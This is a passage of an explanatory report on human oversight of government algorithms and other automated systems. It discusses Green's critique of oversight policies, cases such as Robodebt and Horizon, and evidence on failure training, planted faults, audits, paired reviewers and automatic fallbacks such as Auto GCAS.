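Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies start from the wrong assumption. He examined 41 policies from around the world that call for a person to oversee government algorithms by exercising judgement when the algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does.

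His first objection is that most research finds people unable to do what these policies expect of them. His second is that if reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring human review gives a false sense of security. It lets an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject, and allows the agency and its supplier to blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than leaving decisions to the software. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. It would then have to publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. Some systems would fail at the first stage, even if a person reviewed their decisions.

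The first objection is too sweeping. The call workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores because they could check the original records, so an agency can sometimes supply the evidence that Green asks for. Robodebt strongly supports the second objection. Officials repeatedly defended averaging as a "last resort" used only after recipients had a chance to correct the figures, and the manual step added in 2017 made the scheme look more careful while the unlawful rule stayed in place.

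### Would institutional oversight have stopped them?

Green's approach would probably have worked best against MiDAS. Michigan would have had to show that the system's fraud findings were reliable by comparing some of them with the original records before launch. With an error rate near 93%, even 20 cases would have been enough to reveal the problem.

Whether Green's proposal would have helped with Robodebt depends on whether officials would have told the truth. Cabinet already had to approve the scheme before adoption, but the proposal it approved did not mention averaging. Officials also misled the Ombudsman, who was a second check. A written justification could have left out the same facts. Green's requirement to publish the justification would have been more useful, since welfare groups and academics recognised the flaw in averaging soon after they learned of it. An honest document would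 also have had to include the 95% result from 2014.

Approval in advance would have helped less with Horizon. Testing can find some faults before launch, but others appear only after years of use or come in with an update. The Post Office needed someone independent of the teams that ran the software and prosecuted subpostmasters. That person needed access to Fujitsu's records and the authority to halt prosecutions when similar complaints kept arriving.

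### What individual review adds

The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt was a systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression". This is hard to dispute as a description of the numbers, but it does not imply that governments should spend less effort on individual cases.

Even a sound rule produces some wrong decisions. An employer may have reported the wrong year, or a person may have been too ill to answer a letter, and no approval process can anticipate every such case. Before Robodebt, officers contacted people in these cases and requested pay records. Staff also reviewed cases manually after 2017, but the scheme still let them use average income when the records were missing. The comparison suggests that what reviewers are allowed to examine and do matters more than whether there is a reviewer.

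Individual cases also produce evidence that a rule is wrong. Carney examined one person's debt and found a flaw that affected hundreds of thousands. Masterton and Amato each challenged a single debt, and the Bates litigation began with shortfalls in separate branches. Without the right to contest their own cases, these people could not have challenged the system itself in court.

That evidence reached the courts years late because no one was required to compile the cases. Under the Australian law that Kyrou describes, the head of the new Administrative Review Tribunal must now tell ministers about systemic problems that appear in its cases, and must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. The tribunal can compel a department to attend, and a senior panel can issue decisions that most other members must take into account. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also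 recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017, the month of Carney's ruling. That is plausible, but he concedes that the department could have tried to avoid a panel decision by settling the case. Correction would then have depended on the tribunal's head reporting the pattern anyway and a minister acting on the report.

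## Measures that help operators intervene, and what they achieve

Requiring a tribunal to report systemic problems gives more people the power to correct a faulty rule. Other measures give operators more time or better information. Some measures, such as adaptive time budgets in cars, suit only one kind of machine, but training, planted test faults, second reviewers and automatic fallbacks can work in many fields. The evidence is uneven. Most of the training results come from small simulator experiments, and hardly anyone has measured what audits or complaint systems achieve.

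### Training that includes failures

Employers usually warn operators that a system can fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether letting them experience a failure works better. In it, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two out of ten faults for one group and none for the other.

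The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed this fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also checked the system's readings more often when there was no alarm, about 19 times a minute instead of 14. The training therefore improved the information operators collected for themselves.

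These percentages come from very small groups, 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. The difference also disappeared after one failure. When the aid missed another fault, only 22% of the students who had initially received just a warning missed it too. People seem to learn the same thing from a real failure as from a staged one, but a real failure in a chemical plant could be very expensive.

The training did not prevent a different error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse pattern. People who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust only the function that failed. A course would therefore have to include a failure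 of every important function, which would take longer and require the trainers to know how the system can fail.

Checking the readings did not always help either. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If this means that training achieves nothing, it is too pessimistic about missed alarms, because the trained students missed far fewer faults at first. It is unclear how long this effect lasts, since the students were tested on the same day as the training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that bad experiences with an aid influence people more strongly than good ones, which gives some hope that the effect lasts. But the drivers in Ebinger's simulator watched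 the road more closely only while their car was swerving.

### Practising for unexpected faults

Airline pilots often train for a fault by repeating it in a predictable form. In a Dutch simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised flying a light twin-engined aircraft with a failed engine or rudder. Ten knew what would fail and repeated each exercise several times in a row. The other ten practised the same failures in mixed order, and the timing, wind and side affected varied. Before each new exercise, they knew only that something would go wrong.

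Both groups then had to fly a circuit and land while one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect, a combination they had not practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the others did, and four lost control.

Both groups had flown for about half an hour in practice, so the main extra work was designing the exercises. The varied practice seems to have improved pilots' understanding of what to do after identifying a fault, such as using less power at low speed, when a strong pull from one engine can roll the aircraft over. It did not make them significantly faster at naming the faults in the test. It also did not help significantly with an unrelated fault, a false airspeed reading, which pilots in both groups took about two minutes to identify. The test came soon after the practice, so this experiment cannot show whether the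 benefit would last until a real emergency.

Pilots can also switch off the automation on ordinary flights to prevent the decline in manual skills that Bainbridge feared. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Most still controlled the aircraft well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering guidance display switched off.

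Their mental skills had suffered more. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the route without an error. In another exercise, the experimenters made the pilot's altimeter lag and disabled the warning for it. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude.

Hand-flying alone therefore exercises the skill that pilots lose least. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the faulty instruments no better than the rest, though the study did not test practice as a remedy. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which fits the Dutch result. In private flying, too, a US safety committee has warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain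 (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

### Planted faults

Airport security staff search thousands of X-ray images for weapons that are almost never there. To keep them alert, a technique called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a fictional weapon or bomb to an image, and the screener immediately learns whether they caught it. The EDPS suggests that similar tests could help people who oversee automated decisions.

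Signal detection theory predicts that screeners will catch more real threats if an airport adds planted ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 bags contain a real threat, which is far more than at any airport, and that the screener has a sensitivity of 2 and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. With the best criterion, the screener catches only about 10 of the 100 threats and raises about 5 false alarms. Adding 1,000 planted threats raises the share of images with a threat from 1% to 10%. A screener who fully adjusts the criterion to the new share will catch 46 of the real threats, but will also raise about 180 false alarms.

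In this example, the screener has become more willing to report a threat, but no better at recognising one. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a miss is much more harmful. The immediate feedback may also improve recognition, and Mackworth found that feedback could reduce the decline in attention during a long watch.

Planted faults also let an employer estimate what share of faults its operators miss, which is otherwise very hard to find out. An operator who catches 23 of 50 planted faults has an estimated detection rate of 46%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

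The EDPS gives no figures for how many more real weapons screeners catch with this technique. Airports cannot easily measure this because they do not know how many weapons get through. The technique also has to be harmless. A benefits office can add a fictional file to an official's pile and remove it before anyone acts on it, but a carmaker cannot safely test customers' attention by steering their cars towards a barrier. If the planted faults all look alike, operators may learn to spot only those.

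### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

An official who reads the software's recommendation first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. To prevent this, an employer can make officials record their own decision before they see the software's. Some hospitals encourage radiologists to work this way. This keeps the person's judgment independent of the software's, but it takes time, so it can't help a driver who has three seconds to act.

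In a 2021 online experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff under time pressure might well look for ways around them. The experiment did not follow people over months of work.

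The child-protection teams in Douglas County also reached a view before they opened the score, and only two scores changed a decision. Committing first may therefore make people too reluctant to change their minds when the software is right. But it also lets an employer record officials' decisions before and after they see the recommendation, and count how often they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation and how often the software corrects them.

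### Random audits

Auditors who check a random sample of decisions can discover a fault that officials miss in their daily work. If they can recognise every wrong decision they examine, their chance of finding at least one is

*P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − share of decisions that are wrong)^(number checked)*

If 2% of decisions are wrong, auditors who check 150 files have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. They need the same 150 files whether the agency makes ten thousand decisions a year or ten million. At 12 minutes a file, the check takes 30 hours.

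Random audits can still miss faults that affect only a small group. Suppose a fault affects only people with two employers, who make up 2% of cases, and produces a wrong decision for one in ten of them. Only 0.2% of all decisions are wrong, so auditors need about 1,500 random files for the same 95% chance of finding an error. If they sample that group separately, they need about 30. The EDPS recommends sampling from different groups and checking more cases where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. It also warns that an audit usually finds an error after the decision has taken effect, and does not by itself help people whose files were not selected.

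Auditors have to examine the evidence as well as count how often officials agree with the software. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to judge how likely domestic violence is, and an external audit found that officers went along with its recommendation 95% of the time. Like the 99.4% from the Polish job centres, that figure is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show how many decisions were wrong.

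### Two reviewers who must agree

Adding a second reviewer can double the cost of review and still make the results worse, depending on whose decision is final. The earlier example had 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer who corrected 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changed 5% of the right ones. The table shows the effect of adding a second reviewer who is equally good and makes mistakes independently of the first.

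| Rule for changing a decision | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One reviewer decides | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| Either of two reviewers can change it | 17 | 96 | 99 |
| Both reviewers must agree to change it | 7 | 2 | 15 |

Only the last rule improves on the software. It also takes little extra work, because the second reviewer checks only the 61 decisions that the first wants to change. But it leaves 13 of the original 20 errors uncorrected, so it is a poor choice if those errors would ruin someone.

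The calculation depends on the reviewers being independent, and they often are not. If both read the same misleading screen, they are likely to make the same mistake, and studies have found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. The EDPS notes that two reviewers are less likely to influence each other if they judge a case separately than if the second checks the first one's decision. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as information from a call to the claimant, would help even more. Before relying on the figures in the table, which are calculated rather than observed, an agency would have to measure its own reviewers' error rates.

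### Complaints and the authority to stop

Complaints can give officials information they do not have. The worker whose income Robodebt averaged knew which weeks she had worked. The EDPS recommends giving affected people easy ways to appeal and report errors, then using those reports to look for patterns. An agency could sort complaints by the rule behind each decision and investigate any rule that draws a sharp rise in complaints.

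Complaints are a biased sample of errors, however. People rarely complain about a mistake in their favour, and those who never received the letter cannot complain. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works, and an agency still needs audits.

Whoever finds the fault must be able to stop the system. Knight Capital's staff had no rule for when to disconnect their trading software, and some Polish job centre managers discouraged advisers from changing even one category the software had assigned. An employer can name someone who may halt the system, state when they should, and promise not to punish a halt that proves unnecessary. The promise matters because people can easily see that a halt was unnecessary but may never learn how much damage a justified one prevented.

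Formal permission to intervene may not be enough if employees think their employer wants a different result. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from software designed to reduce bias than from software that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

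No trial seems to have compared otherwise similar organisations with and without a right to halt the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) similarly conclude in *Rethinking the Loop* that existing research does not establish which kinds of oversight work in public benefits generally, or what training staff need. They advise agencies to monitor whether their chosen method works. This is sensible, though an agency that assesses its own method has a reason to overstate its success.

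### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

Some faults leave too little time for any of these measures. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they black out in a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes accounted for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes of this kind in the last two months of 2014. That September, the Air Force had begun installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which corrects the pilot's failure by flying the recovery itself. Within four months, it had saved two pilots.

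Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, as Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it at any time. It waits until the last moment, when

*height above the ground = height lost while rolling + height lost while pulling up + safety margin*

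A warning has to come earlier than an automatic recovery, because the aircraft keeps descending while the pilot responds. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 900 km/h, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. If rolling level takes 1 second, the aircraft loses 125 metres in the roll and about another 210 in a 5 g pull-up. Without a safety margin, the automatic system could therefore start the recovery 335 metres above the ground. If a pilot needs 3 seconds to respond, a warning would have to sound at 710 metres. A pilot practising an attack may well be diving on purpose at that height, so the warning would often be false. By removing the human response time, the designers also removed most of the reason for false alarms.

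The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. Counting saves takes some judgement, since a pilot might have recovered at the last moment, but there is little doubt about one student pilot who was unconscious when the system began to pull up. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths in ground collisions. The system is also on the F-35, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing it on two more types of aircraft.

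### When an automatic fallback is better

An automatic fallback is likely to do better than a person when the person cannot respond in time, the machine can detect the danger reliably, and one action is almost always safe. Auto GCAS meets all these conditions. Terrain is fixed, so it can be mapped, and an aircraft about to hit it almost always needs to climb.

The fallback can also introduce new faults. An error in the map or the measured position could make Auto GCAS pull up for no reason or fail to act near a hill. MCAS, which also moved the controls without a pilot's command, shows the danger of software that relies on one faulty sensor and keeps repeating its action. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore put avoiding harm first, avoiding interference with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control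 Barrier Functions* (2025) lists what avoiding harm requires: the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

An automatic ground collision avoidance system needs extensive testing because it rarely acts. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a programme with more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. The programme included low flights to check that the system did not pull up unnecessarily.

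Service records can take much longer to provide evidence. Garmin's Autoland, for small civil aircraft, can take over if the pilot is incapacitated, choose an airport, radio air traffic control and land. It activates automatically or when anyone on board presses a button. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which ended in a safe landing. That is encouraging, but a system that failed half the time would also have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single emergency.

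Automatic recovery from a dive is harder to introduce on airliners than on fighters. According to an article on ground collision avoidance from NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, engineers see no technical obstacle to installing it, but airline pilots insist on final authority, and designers would need to find out where the system might interfere with normal flying. An automatic system also has less to improve on an airliner, where two pilots watch for terrain with the help of alarms, than on a fighter, whose only pilot may be unconscious.

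A single safe action is often harder to find on the road and in offices. Even a stopped car can be a hazard in a motorway lane or block an ambulance at a junction. For benefits, the safest fallback may be to keep paying until an official has checked the evidence. The agency could try to recover any money people were not owed, whereas a claimant who loses a home because payments were wrongly stopped may not get it back.
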